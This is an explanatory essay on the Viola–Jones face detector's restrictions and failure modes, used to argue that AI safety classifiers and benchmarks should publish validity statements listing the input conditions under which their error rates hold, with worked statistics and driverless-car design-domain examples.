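# Stating when a classifier or test result holds: what the Viola–Jones face detector's restrictions suggest for AI safety classifiers and evaluations

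## What the Viola–Jones face detector requires of an image

The Viola–Jones face detector, which Paul Viola and Michael Jones presented in 2001, is a program that finds human faces in photographs and video. It takes a grey-scale picture and returns a box around each face it finds, but it does not identify whose face it is. On a desktop computer of the time, it processed 15 small pictures a second, roughly 15 times as fast as the quickest comparable system. Programmers still use it where computing power is scarce.

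The Viola–Jones detector works only on faces that are roughly upright, turned towards the camera, decently lit and uncovered. In a later paper, Viola and Jones briefly described when it fails. Other writers have since separated the restrictions a user can get round by adjusting the picture from those that no adjustment removes.

People who build AI systems also publish error rates, both for the classifiers that screen what users ask a chatbot and for the tests run on new models. Those rates hold for some inputs and not for others. Should they come with a list of conditions, as the face detector's more or less did? Viola and Jones never raised the question, and the argument by comparison may turn out to be a poor one. The detector is still a good place to start, because it has few conditions and a reader can see where each comes from. A *validity condition* is a stated property of the input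 or the setting under which a reported error rate should hold.

### How the detector works

The Viola–Jones detector looks at a square window of 24 by 24 pixels and decides whether it holds a face. It shifts the window a little and decides again until it has covered the whole picture, then repeats the scan with larger windows, each 1.25 times the size of the last. A picture of 384 by 288 pixels needs 12 window sizes. In *Robust Real-Time Face Detection*, Viola and Jones (2004) scanned 75 million windows in a test set of 130 pictures.

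Inside each window the program measures *rectangle features*. A two-rectangle feature is the difference between the total brightness of the pixels in one rectangle and the total in a neighbouring one. Other features use three rectangles in a row, comparing the outer pair with the middle one, or four in a chequerboard. There are about 160,000 ways to place these patterns in a 24 by 24 window.

Adding up all those pixels afresh for every feature would be slow. The detector owes much of its speed to a table called the *integral image*, which stores at each point the total brightness of everything above it and to its left:

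$$ii(x,y)=\sum_{x'\le x,\;y'\le y} i(x',y')$$

where $i$ is the brightness of a pixel. The sum over any rectangle then takes four look-ups, however big the rectangle is: the value at the bottom right corner, minus the values at the top right and bottom left, plus the value at the top left. A large window therefore costs no more to check than a small one.

Adding a cut-off turns a single feature into a crude classifier, which outputs "face" if the difference falls on one side and "not a face" if it falls on the other. Even the best of these get 10 to 30% of the examples wrong. AdaBoost, a learning algorithm that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1995, combines many crude classifiers into a good one. It starts by giving each labelled example window a weight. In each round it tries every feature with every useful cut-off and keeps the combination with the lowest weighted error, $\varepsilon$.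 It then multiplies the weight of each example that the chosen feature got right by $\beta=\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, which is less than one, so that the mistakes count for more in the next round. The final classifier takes a vote of the chosen features, weighting each by $\log(1/\beta)$ so that more accurate features count for more. A window passes if the weighted votes for "face" reach half the total.

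A classifier built from 200 features chosen in this way found 95% of faces and raised a false alarm on one in 14,084 empty windows. At that rate, the 75 million windows in the test pictures would produce about 5,300 false alarms, or 41 per picture. Viola and Jones wanted a rate closer to one in a million. More features would lower the rate, but each one adds computing time on every window, and nearly all windows are empty.

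Their answer was a *cascade*, a sequence of classifiers that mostly get larger. The first has only two features, and Viola and Jones set its threshold low enough that it passes nearly every face while rejecting about half of the windows without one. The remaining windows go on to a classifier with ten features, then to two with 25 features each, then to three with 50 each, and so on. The finished detector has 38 stages and 6,060 features. (The version in Viola and Jones's 2001 conference paper, *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, had 6,061.) Because the first two stages reject most windows, the program computes only about eight features per window on average.

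Rejection at any stage is final. No later stage can bring a window back, so the detection rate of the whole cascade is a product,

$$D=d_1\times d_2\times\cdots\times d_K,$$

where $d_i$ is the share of faces that stage $i$ passes, out of those that reach it. The false positive rate multiplies in the same way. This is why modest stages add up to a good detector: ten stages that each pass 99% of faces and 30% of non-faces give a detection rate of about 90% and some six false alarms per million windows.

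The same arithmetic makes the detector sensitive to unfamiliar pictures. For 38 equal stages to find 90% of faces, each must pass about 99.7% of the faces that reach it. If a change in the pictures, such as a tilted head, lowered every stage's rate to 97%, the detector would find about 31% of faces. Real stages are not equal, and a tilt would not affect them all equally, but a small loss at each stage can still compound into a large loss overall.

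### What people designed and what the program learned

The detector is only partly hand-designed, though people sometimes use that label to distinguish it from neural networks that learn their features from data. Viola and Jones chose the types of feature and the window size by hand, and for the first seven stages they guided how many features to use, to save training time. AdaBoost then used examples to select features from the 160,000 candidates and set their cut-offs, without anyone specifying that eyes are dark.

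Viola and Jones trained the detector on 4,916 faces in pictures from a random crawl of the web. A person drew a box around each face, from just above the eyebrows to about halfway between the mouth and the chin. The researchers enlarged each box by half, cut it out and scaled it to 24 by 24 pixels, without lining up the eyes. The non-faces came from about 9,500 pictures with no face in them, which contain about 350 million windows. For each stage after the first, the non-face examples were windows that the earlier stages had wrongly let through.

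The detector is restricted to frontal, upright faces because all of its training faces were frontal and upright, not because anyone programmed that rule. Its tolerance also came from the training photographs, since a box drawn by eye around a slightly leaning face teaches the program to accept such faces. This matters for the comparison with AI systems because conditions that come from training data can exist without anybody noticing them, whereas design decisions would already be listed in somebody's notes.

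### What the first two features imply

The first two features AdaBoost selected are easy to interpret. A window scores on one if a wide band across the eyes is darker than a band across the upper cheeks, and on the other if the eyes are darker than the bridge of the nose. These two comparisons are enough to work out most of the detector's restrictions without testing it on any images.

The rectangles stay level when a head tilts, so the detector needs the eyes to be level too. An eye five pixels from the middle of the window moves up or down by about 1.3 pixels when the head tilts 15 degrees, and by about 3.5 pixels when it tilts 45 degrees. In a window only 24 pixels high, that is enough to move the eye out of a narrow band and into the region meant to cover the cheek.

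The comparison with the nose requires an eye on either side of a bright ridge. When the head turns to profile, one eye is hidden and the ridge becomes the edge of the face. Both comparisons also assume that the cheeks and nose catch more light than the eye sockets, which a lamp below the chin could reverse. A hand over the eyes removes the dark band, while a hand over the mouth affects neither comparison.

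The first two features suggest which conditions an image must meet, but they don't show how far a face can tilt before the detector misses it. A face also has to pass all 38 stages, which include 6,058 other features, and nobody can infer a condition by looking at one of the later features.

### The failures that Viola and Jones reported

The 2001 conference paper describes a detector for "frontal upright faces" and has no passage on where the detector fails. The 2004 paper has a short, carefully worded one under the heading "Failure Modes".

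Viola and Jones write that "informal observation" suggests the detector can find faces tilted up to about 15 degrees either way in the plane of the picture, and faces turned up to about 45 degrees out of that plane, towards a profile view. Beyond this it "becomes unreliable". They attribute the tolerance for rotation to the rough alignment of the training faces. Both figures are their estimates from watching the detector run on a number of pictures, and they did not measure detection rate against angle on a set of tilted faces.

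Viola and Jones report that the detector sometimes fails under harsh backlighting, when the face is very dark and the background relatively light. They also report that a different way of normalising brightness improves the detection rate in these images but takes much more computing time.

The detector fails on "significantly occluded faces". It usually misses a face if the eyes are covered, but usually still finds one if the mouth is covered.

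The remark about backlighting needs explaining because the detector already contains a correction for light. A *correction*, or normalisation, changes the input so that it meets a validity condition again, and leaves the classifier as it is. The program divides each feature by the standard deviation of the brightness in the window, which measures how much the pixels vary, before comparing the feature with its cut-off. Suppose a third of the pixels in a window are eye region at brightness 60, a third are cheek at 120 and a third are background at 90. The standard deviation is 24.5, so the difference of 60 between eye and cheek becomes 2.4 after the division. If the whole scene is dimmed to a third of its brightness, the difference falls to 20 and the standard deviation to 8.2, so the result is still 2.4 and the dimming does not affect the comparison with the cut-off.

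If the same dim face is in front of a bright window, so that the background rises to 240, the eyes and cheeks still differ by 20. But the standard deviation rises to 99, nearly all of it due to the background, and the normalised difference falls to 0.2. The correction has reduced the contrast of a face that is as visible as it was in the dim room. This is probably what goes wrong in backlit pictures, though Viola and Jones do not give a mechanism. It would explain why the normalisation that needs more computation helps, since it discards outlying pixels before measuring the spread.

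Viola and Jones's test set consists of frontal faces, and most of them are not occluded, as *A Fast and Accurate Unconstrained Face Detector* (2014) notes. A good score on it could not have revealed the detector's failures with profiles or covered eyes, which Viola and Jones found by watching the program run. Yet in their conclusions, in both 2001 and 2004, they point to the wide range of lighting, scale, pose and camera in their test pictures, and argue that systems which work on them are "unlikely to be brittle or limited to a single set of conditions". The 2001 paper makes this claim without mentioning the failures.

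### What later tests added

Jafek, Eicholtz and colleagues (2018) later measured some of these failures in *Factor analysis in automated face detection*. They ran detectors of the Viola–Jones type on 9,688 roadside photographs of people in vehicles and compared the effects of six factors, including brightness, contrast and eyewear. Occlusion had the largest effect, with the detection rate falling by 54% between uncovered and severely covered faces. This agrees with the 2004 passage and shows how large the effect is, at least for faces behind windscreens.

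The detector also misses more faces when people wear glasses in harsh light. *Can We Boost the Power of the Viola-Jones Face Detector Using Pre-processing?* (Afifi, Nasser and colleagues, 2017) reports that a ready-made Viola–Jones detector found a face in 99.39% of the pictures in the Yale Face Database A, a widely used research collection. On 2,662 pictures of people in glasses under difficult light, it scored 66.68% without lighting correction. That score is the number of hits divided by the total of hits, false alarms and misses. The share of faces found works out at about 71.5%.

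The same experiment showed that blur, which the "Failure Modes" passage does not mention, also makes the detector miss faces. When Afifi and colleagues artificially blurred these pictures, the share of faces found dropped to about 57% at the mildest level, 37% at the middle level and 20% at the strongest. Blur affects other detectors too. In *A Fast and Accurate Unconstrained Face Detector*, a newer program beat Viola–Jones on four sets of 100 pictures, chosen for difficult pose, light, covering and blur, but its own performance fell most on covering and blur. Viola and Jones reported failures honestly in 2004, but their list was incomplete, which is roughly what one should expect when two people make a list by looking at pictures.

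Such failures can also affect some people more than others. In December 2009, a video of an HP webcam failing to follow a Black user's face drew more than 300,000 views, according to *HP's 'racist' webcam* in The Christian Science Monitor. An HP spokesman, Tony Welch, said the software measured contrast "between the eyes and the upper cheek and nose" and might have difficulty when there was too little light in the foreground, as The Register (2009) also reported. HP did not name its algorithm, so it may not have been Viola–Jones, but the first two features in Viola–Jones make the comparison Welch described.

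If his explanation is right, whether a face is "well lit" depends on the person's skin as well as the room. Darker skin reflects less light, so in the same dim room the camera records a smaller difference between eye and cheek, and the condition presumably fails sooner as the light dims. A user could sit where a colleague's webcam had worked and still be outside the conditions, with no way of knowing it. HP published its advice on lighting after the complaint.

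### The later list of restrictions

Many people now learn about the detector from a widely read encyclopedia entry rather than from the papers, and the entry describes the restrictions differently. According to the entry, the algorithm detects only faces that are in full view, frontal, upright, well lit and large enough to fill most of the frame, in images of a fixed resolution. The entry describes these restrictions as less severe than they look, because one can scale or rotate a picture, or correct its brightness, to bring it closer to the requirements. It calls only the frontal requirement "non-negotiable", because no simple operation turns a side view into a front view, though one can train a separate detector for each angle.

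| Property of the face | Viola and Jones in 2004 | Encyclopedia entry |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt within the picture | Works up to about 15 degrees either way | Must be upright; rotate the picture |
| Turn of the head | Works up to about 45 degrees towards profile | Must be frontal; "non-negotiable" |
| Light | Harsh backlighting sometimes causes failures; a costlier normalisation helps | Must be well lit; correct the brightness |
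| Covering | Usually fails with the eyes covered, usually works with the mouth covered | Must be in full view; no remedy offered |
| Size | Not among the failures; the program scans at many sizes | Must fill most of the frame; scale the picture |

The division into restrictions that a user can correct and those that a user cannot comes from the encyclopedia entry. Viola and Jones do not sort the detector's failures, and they suggest only one remedy, for backlighting. The entry is also stricter than their paper about rotation, and it gives no angles. Someone who read only the entry would conclude that the detector will miss a head turned by 30 degrees, although Viola and Jones estimate that it will probably find it.

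Oddly, the entry lists "full view" as the first restriction but neither offers a remedy for covered faces nor argues that none exists. Yet Viola and Jones were bluntest about this failure, and it did the most harm in the roadside photographs. A picture of a face behind a scarf does not contain the hidden part of the face, so it is hard to see what adjustment could help. By the entry's own reasoning, a full view looks about as non-negotiable as a frontal one.

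### Safety classifiers, benchmarks and error rates

A *safety classifier* is a model that labels requests to an AI system, or the system's answers, as allowed or harmful. It usually gives each text a score and flags the text if the score is above a *threshold*. The *false negative rate* is the share of harmful texts that it misses, so a classifier that lets through 5 of 100 harmful requests has a false negative rate of 5% and a *detection rate* of 95%. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless texts that it wrongly flags. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate. The face detector has the same tradeoff, and found 76.1% of the test faces at a setting that gave 10 false alarms and 94.1% at a setting that gave 422. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

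Both rates come from a test on particular data. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test cases with a rule for scoring the results, such as the 130 pictures of frontal faces or a list of questions for a language model. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to build or test a classifier and the data it is used on later. Profile views are a distribution shift for the face detector. A long request in Swahili is one for a safety classifier tested on short requests in English, and the error rates from the test may not hold for that request. Anybody can guess most of the shifts that will make the face detector less accurate by looking at two rectangles and a page of training photographs. A safety classifier built on a language model has no features that are as easy to inspect, so its developers have to find some other way to learn when its test results hold.

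## How to find the conditions and write them down

To find the conditions under which an error rate holds, a developer can collect candidate conditions, give each a measurable definition and a range, measure the error rate inside, at the edge of and outside that range, and record the results. The published record, called a *validity statement*, lists the conditions, the evidence for each and what happens outside them.

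Makers of driverless cars have published about half of such a statement for years. That half is the *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions they designed a system for. Several of the methods below come from engineers who test cars, trains and aircraft, where most conditions are physical quantities. Text is harder to measure, so these methods only partly apply to it.

### The claim behind a condition

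The four steps should end in a claim with two halves, an assumption about the input and a guarantee about the error rate. Engineers call this an *assume–guarantee* claim. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, use a probabilistic version for AI agents: if the surroundings satisfy an assumption, a component delivers a stated property with a stated probability. For a classifier the claim becomes

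$$\Pr(\text{error}\mid x\in C)\le e,\quad\text{with confidence }1-\delta.$$

Here $C$ is the set of inputs that meet every condition, and $e$ is the developer's claimed upper limit on the error rate for those inputs. A confidence of 95% means that if the developer drew many fresh test sets and computed a limit from each, at least 95 in 100 of those limits would be true. "Error" has to mean either a miss or a false alarm, so a classifier needs two such claims, one for each.

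The claim covers only inputs in $C$. A developer could therefore make a classifier look better than it is by narrowing $C$ to easy inputs, so readers need to know what share of real requests falls inside $C$.

Claims of this form can be chained, with one component's guarantee serving as the next one's assumption. If a language detector passes 98% of harmful English requests to the classifier, and the classifier catches 95% of those, the two together catch about 93%.

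The error rate also depends on the mix of inputs within $C$. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on a set of 100 cats and 900 dogs. Both figures are correct, and both sets contain only the kinds of picture the program should handle. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy on photographs taken there at random would be 90.7%.

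The developer can either state the mix along with the error rate or divide $C$ into smaller sets until the error rate is about the same throughout each one, so that the mix inside a set no longer matters. Wiesbrock considers the second option ideal but concedes that hardly anyone has the resources to do it systematically. He reports that even a rough model of the real mix gives much better results than ignoring it.

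### Collecting candidates

Candidates come from the training data, the features, the test data and failures in use.

A developer looks in the training data for whatever nearly all the examples share, because training did not require the classifier to work without it. For the face detector, this was a frontal, upright pose. For a safety classifier, it might be the language, the length, a single turn of conversation, or the year in which people wrote the requests. The classifier's features are less useful for finding conditions when nobody can interpret them, but a few design limits are still clear, such as the longest text the model can take in at once. The developer also needs to check the test data separately, because an error rate is not evidence about inputs that the test left out, even if the training data contained many of them.

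Failures in use can reveal conditions that a search through the data would miss, as the complaint about HP's webcam did. When HP replied on December 21, 2009, 11 days after the video went up, it was still looking for the root causes, according to eWeek. One candidate condition, based on HP's provisional explanation, is that the front of the face must be lit well enough for the camera to register the contrast between eyes and cheeks.

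The magazine Consumer Reports then tested the webcam. It confirmed that the camera needed foreground light and found that the darker a user's skin, the closer they seemed to have to sit, as Consumerist's *Consumer Reports Tests "Racist" HP Webcam* (2009) reported. HP's explanation had not mentioned distance. It took a customer and a magazine to show that the undeclared condition involved light, skin and distance together.

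### Making a candidate measurable

"Well lit" needs a measurable definition before anyone can test it. The difference in brightness between eye and cheek in the picture is a better measure than the amount of light in the room, because it depends on both the lighting and the user's skin. A single range for room light would be wrong for users with darker skin.

Measuring that difference requires knowing where the eyes are. A tester can mark them by hand, but a webcam can't locate them when it has failed to find the face. A condition may therefore need two measures, an exact one for the test and a rougher one that still works in use.

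Text length is easy to count. A developer could measure "in English" as the share of sentences that a language detector assigns to English, and "ordinary spelling" as the share of words that appear in a dictionary. Subject matter is harder to measure because topics do not lie on a scale, so they have no boundary to test at. The best a developer can do is list the topics the test covered.

In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) set out a method for measurable conditions. It does not cover purely categorical ones. Their example is VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They divided the difference in altitude into 100 bins, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32, and the time until the closest approach into 60. Those four quantities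 alone make 6,144,000 combinations. The team had only 1.97 million recorded states, so the records could not have covered every combination.

Stefani and colleagues shrink the problem by excluding combinations that cannot occur or cannot matter. For example, two aircraft that are seconds from their closest approach and still far apart in altitude will not collide, whatever the system advises. Such exclusions removed about 60% of the space. Developers of safety classifiers can do the same on a smaller scale, for instance by excluding one-message conversations that switch language between messages.

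Testers have to use judgement in choosing how wide to make the bins. Wider bins require fewer tests but can hide a failure that occurs in only part of a bin's range. Stefani and colleagues count a combination as covered once it contains one recorded case, and they state that such coverage is only a precondition for showing that the system behaves correctly. Estimating an error rate takes far more than one case per combination.

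### Measuring the error rate

For each condition, the tester measures the error rate well inside the claimed range, at its edge and outside it. The range is too narrow if the classifier does as well outside it as inside, and too wide if the error rate has already risen at the edge.

The number of examples follows from a standard formula. To estimate a rate near $p$ to within a margin $d$ at 95% confidence, a tester needs about

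$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

examples. For a miss rate near 10% and a margin of 3 percentage points, this is $3.84\times 0.09/0.0009$, or about 384. All of them must be harmful requests, because a classifier cannot miss a harmless one. Halving the margin would take four times as many. False alarms need a separate sample of harmless requests, but those are plentiful. Harmful ones may not be: if one request in 1,000 is harmful, a tester who samples real traffic at random has to label about 384,000 requests to collect 384.

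Suppose the classifier misses 38 of the 384. The estimated miss rate is 9.9%, with an interval from about 7% to 13%. Since $e$ is an upper limit, the claim should use 13% rather than 10%.

A smaller test can sometimes support a bound on the miss rate. If a classifier catches all 59 of 59 harmful requests, its miss rate is below 5% with 95% confidence, because a classifier with a miss rate of 5% would catch all 59 less than one time in 20. But a fairly good classifier would usually fail this test. One with a true miss rate of 3% would pass only about one time in six.

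These numbers are manageable for one condition. But five conditions, such as length, language, spelling, number of messages and the share of the text that is computer code, make $3^5=243$ combinations if each has three levels (inside, edge and outside). At 384 examples per combination, the test needs about 93,000 harmful requests. Even then, with a separate 95% confidence interval for each combination, about 12 of the 243 intervals would miss the true rate by chance. Being 95% confident that all the intervals contain their true rates would take roughly 1,380 examples per combination, or 335,000 in all.

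Hardly anybody will do this, so testers find ways to use fewer examples. One way is to vary one condition at a time while keeping the others well inside their ranges. With five conditions, this takes 11 settings (one with every condition inside its range, plus two for each condition) and about 4,200 examples. It shows the effect of each departure on its own, but not the effect of several together.

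The usual alternative in software testing is to choose settings so that, for any two conditions, each level of one appears at least once with each level of the other. Five conditions at three levels have 90 such pairs of levels, and 11 well-chosen settings cover them all. Varying one condition at a time also takes 11 settings but covers far fewer combinations of levels. The pairwise results are harder to interpret, though, because several conditions change from one setting to the next, so the tester needs further tests to find which condition caused a bad result.

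Pair testing also gives up combinations of three or more. Here there are 270 ways to choose levels for three conditions, and 11 settings can contain at most 110 of them. The HP webcam shows what this could mean in practice. Suppose, in line with what Consumer Reports found, that it lost a face only when the user had darker skin, the light was dim and the user sat far away. Four trials cover every pair:

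| Skin | Light | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter | Bright | Near | Follows the face |
| Lighter | Dim | Far | Follows the face |
| Darker | Bright | Far | Follows the face |
| Darker | Dim | Near | Follows the face |
| Darker | Dim | Far | Loses the face, but this trial is not in the plan |

The webcam passes all four trials, so a tester who followed the plan would have reported no problem with skin, light or distance, alone or in pairs.

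Pair testing also gives rare and common inputs about the same weight, so the average error rate across the tested settings is not the rate users will encounter. Wiesbrock makes this objection to combinatorial methods in general, and *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) raises it against an earlier attempt to test ODDs in this way. A tester who knows how often each combination occurs can reweight the results, but pair testing leaves 232 of the 243 combinations untested. The European Union's aviation regulator asks for test data that are both complete and representative. Pair testing on its own provides neither, though it is a sensible way to look for problems when few tests can be run.

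### What to record

An entry in a validity statement needs six fields.

| Field | What to write |
|---|---|
| Condition | The property of the input or setting, in words |
| How to measure it | A tool or rule exact enough for someone else to get the same value |
| Range | The values, or the list of categories, within which the error rate should hold |
| Evidence | The test data, the number of examples, how the testers chose them, and their mix |
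| Error inside | The miss rate and the false positive rate, each with its upper limit |
| Behaviour outside | The error rate beyond the range, or an admission that nobody has measured it |

Viola and Jones's 2004 remark about tilted faces would fill four of these entries if we count "informal observation" as evidence, but it would leave the measurement method and error rate blank. The classifier's version and threshold belong at the top of the statement because changing either can alter every entry.

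### Operational design domains

The field of driverless cars has the longest experience with lists of conditions. California's regulations define an ODD by factors such as geographic area, road type, speed, weather and time of day. According to the state's utilities commission (CPUC, 2026), a manufacturer must identify its ODD when it applies for a permit, and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) reviews the application.

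The domain in Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) covers freeways, city streets and rural roads, at all speed limits and all hours, in all rain and fog. It excludes driverless operation when snow or ice has built up widely on the road. The statement does not mention construction zones. In the terms of an assume–guarantee claim, it describes the conditions $C$ but gives no error rate $e$ for any of them.

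In May 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on freeways, and the company paused its freeway rides. Its federal recall report, filed in June, described more than a dozen such incursions (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). By the end of July the cars were returning to freeways (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). On November 5, three of them entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

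The DMV removed freeways from Waymo's permit on November 11. In a statement to KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*), its spokesman called the driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident had involved no injuries or collisions, and described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". But *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported that the company stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including three outside California.

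Most of the failures involved construction zones, but the DMV excluded freeways, including the many miles with no roadworks. A rule against driverless cars only in freeway construction zones would depend on the cars recognising those zones, which they had just failed to do reliably, whereas the type of road is on the map. This is a good practical reason for the broader rule, though the DMV did not give it. A condition that is too broad but easy to check may protect people better than an exact one that relies on the faulty system to enforce it.

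Waymo also points to an 82% reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers over its driverless miles. That figure can be accurate despite the November incidents, because an average over a whole domain can hide a kind of situation that the cars handle badly. Before it reopens the freeways, the DMV wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, which in effect means evidence for each condition.

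### From driving to other AI systems

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed ODDs for AI systems in general. She argues that nobody can assess the risk of a general-purpose model with no stated domain, because it has too many possible uses. She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and do not try to certify vehicles in general. Under her proposal, a developer who wants to offer a model for medicine and for law would assess it separately for each.

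Khlaaf sorts the contents of a domain under five headings: the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as race, language and disability, and the assets at stake. These are prompts for an assessor more than conditions with ranges, and she leaves estimating likelihoods to later work. The prompts can still be useful, since an HP engineer who used her list in 2009 would have seen "race" and might have tested the webcam on colleagues of different races.

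Bensalem and colleagues extend the idea to AI agents. Existing ODDs describe the physical surroundings, the sensors and the context, and Bensalem and colleagues add who has authorised what and which social rules apply. In their example, a robot on a care round is told to visit three rooms, but staff have closed one of them for a clinical procedure. The closed room is outside the domain even though the robot could physically drive in. Their architecture is a sketch, and they do not settle how to keep its guarantees when conditions drift from the data the guarantees are based on.

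### Deriving the domain from data

Experts usually write an ODD by hand, early in a project. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, compute one from records. Each recorded situation is a point in a space whose axes are quantities such as altitude and speed. The method places a smooth bump around every point, with a height $\alpha_i(x)$ that is 1 at the point itself and falls towards zero with distance, and combines the bumps into a single score:

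$$\alpha(x)=1-\prod_{i}\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr).$$

The score is close to 1 wherever records are dense. A new situation counts as inside the domain if its score reaches a cut-off. The researchers set this cut-off using held-out records, so that the domain would wrongly exclude no more than a chosen share of similar situations.

Christensen and colleagues tried this on the vertical half of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true domain they already knew, using 622,110 recorded states. They allowed the method to exclude 10% of situations like the recorded ones. More than 99% of the test situations it accepted were inside the domain. But it accepted only 59% of the test situations that were inside the domain, because the records included no states from large parts of it. For the horizontal half, it accepted 46%.

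They also compared the method with a cruder one that draws the tightest convex boundary around the records and accepts everything inside it. They deliberately removed a region of the data, then tested both methods on points from that region. The convex boundary accepted 55% of them, and the bumps accepted 4%. A validity statement written as a list of separate ranges describes a box, which is even looser than a convex boundary and may contain whole regions where nobody has tested anything.

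A domain computed this way shows where the records are dense, but Christensen and colleagues note that it does not show where the system is safe. The domain includes dangerous situations that occur often in the records and excludes harmless ones that do not appear in them. The method can therefore suggest good candidate ranges, but somebody still has to measure the error rates. A person also has to decide which quantities to record. If nobody at HP had thought to record contrast or skin tone, the method could not have revealed that the webcam depended on them.

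### Conditions that nobody listed

In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid argue that people describe an operating domain in terms of what they notice, such as road markings and weather. A neural network works on arrays of numbers, so its failures need not follow human categories. Fog, for example, is difficult for people but may not be for the network. Ryan and McDermid describe an image-recognition program that labelled street art on a building as a bus. An engineer listing the operating conditions would probably not think to exclude murals.

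Ryan and McDermid expect that tightening the human list, testing more unusual cases and training on more data will fill a few gaps and may leave people falsely confident. They would rather examine the trained model to find its actual domain, then revise the human list to match. They are unsure how feasible this is. They add that retraining may change the model's domain, so the work might have to be repeated for each new version.

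Their criticism is convincing against a bare list of conditions, like most ODDs. It applies less to a list with error rates attached, because testing can show that the rates are wrong. A tester can draw a random sample of real inputs that meet every listed condition and measure the miss rate. If it is clearly above $e$, and the mix of inputs has not changed, the classifier probably depends on something not on the list. The tester can then sort the sample by other properties to see where the misses are concentrated.

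That check has limited power. With 384 examples split into two equal halves, it can reveal only gaps of about six percentage points or more, because smaller ones could easily be chance. Problems confined to small groups are even harder to detect. If 2% of harmful requests share an unlisted property and the classifier misses all of them, the overall miss rate rises from 10% to 11.8%, well within the original test's 3-point margin. A webcam maker would have seen nothing odd in its average results if users with dark skin in dim rooms had made up 2% of its test panel. To find the problem before customers did, it would have had to recruit such users on purpose.

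## How to tell which departures can be corrected

A *departure* is an input or setting that breaks a validity condition. Users of the face detector can correct some departures. They can turn a sideways photograph upright and run the detector again, and the published error rate should roughly hold. If the person was looking away from the camera, turning the photograph won't help. The encyclopedia entry on Viola–Jones sorts the detector's restrictions by whether users can correct a departure, but it gives no general rule for deciding, which may be why it leaves covered faces unsorted.

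A workable rule has three parts. A correction can undo a departure if:

1. the departure keeps the information that decides the label;
2. a program can estimate the size of the departure from the input, or try every size it could have;
3. the classifier tolerates whatever error the correction leaves behind.

The sideways photograph meets all the conditions for correction. Its pixels are all there, a program can try several angles, and the detector still works on a face that ends up a few degrees off. The other restrictions are less clear-cut. When a departure doesn't meet the conditions, the reason matters, because a bad estimate needs a different remedy from missing information.

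### Lighting

Suppose a change of light multiplies the brightness $x$ of every pixel in a window by $a$ and adds $b$. A stronger lamp raises $a$, and haze adds to $b$. If the original pixels have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the new ones have mean $am+b$ and standard deviation $as$. Subtracting the new mean and dividing by the new standard deviation gives

$$\frac{(ax+b)-(am+b)}{as}=\frac{x-m}{s}.$$

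Neither $a$ nor $b$ appears on the right, so the classifier receives the same numbers under either light. Nobody has to measure the lighting, because the correction uses only the window's own mean and standard deviation. It works only if $a$ is positive. In a photographic negative, $a$ is negative but the standard deviation is still positive, so every normalised value changes sign and the eyes come out brighter than the cheeks.

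Viola and Jones leave out the subtraction because their features compare equal areas (if the middle rectangle of a three-rectangle feature counts twice), so $b$ adds the same amount to both sides and cancels. They still need the standard deviation of every window for the division. They compute it quickly from two integral images, one of the brightness and one of its square, since the variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. They also normalised all the training windows, because cut-offs that AdaBoost chose using raw brightness would not fit the normalised features.

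The cancellation fails at the ends of the camera's range. An ordinary grey-scale picture stores brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255. If an eye is stored as 60 and a cheek as 120, twice the light makes them 120 and 240, and normalisation recovers the original pattern. Five times the light should make them 300 and 600, but the camera stores both as 255, and no choice of $a$ and $b$ can recover the difference between them. The difference is also lost at a hundredth of the light, where the values would be 0.6 and 1.2 and both round to 1.

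Correction can become unreliable even while some difference in brightness remains. When only a few steps of brightness separate eye from cheek, dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies the sensor's random noise by the same factor as the difference. This may be part of why HP's webcam had trouble with darker skin in dim rooms, though HP never said so.

The detector fails on backlit faces for a different reason. The face and the background have different values of $a$ and $b$, so the standard deviation of the whole window is a poor estimate for the face, even when the contrast within the face survives. The remedy that Viola and Jones mention is in effect a better estimate. Correcting the brightness therefore works for a dim picture, is not enough for a backlit one, and does not help with an overexposed one.

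### Rotation

Turning a picture moves its pixels around and destroys very little, apart from corners that leave the frame and a slight blur where the program has to average neighbouring pixels. The program doesn't need to know the angle either. If a detector tolerates a tilt of $\tau$ degrees either way, copies of the picture turned in steps of $2\tau$ will bring every face to within $\tau$ degrees of upright in at least one copy. The number of copies is

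$$\frac{360}{2\tau}=\frac{360}{30}=12$$

for the tolerance of 15 degrees that Viola and Jones estimated. Tioh, Basari and colleagues (2018), in *The Utilization of Feature based Viola-Jones Method for Face Detection*, use this method, turning the picture in steps of 30 degrees and running the detector at each step.

Twelve rotated copies leave no margin for error, because a face halfway between two of them is 15 degrees off in both, which is the limit of the tolerance that two people judged by eye. With 24 copies, every face would be within 7.5 degrees of upright in at least one copy, but the detector would have to do twice the work.

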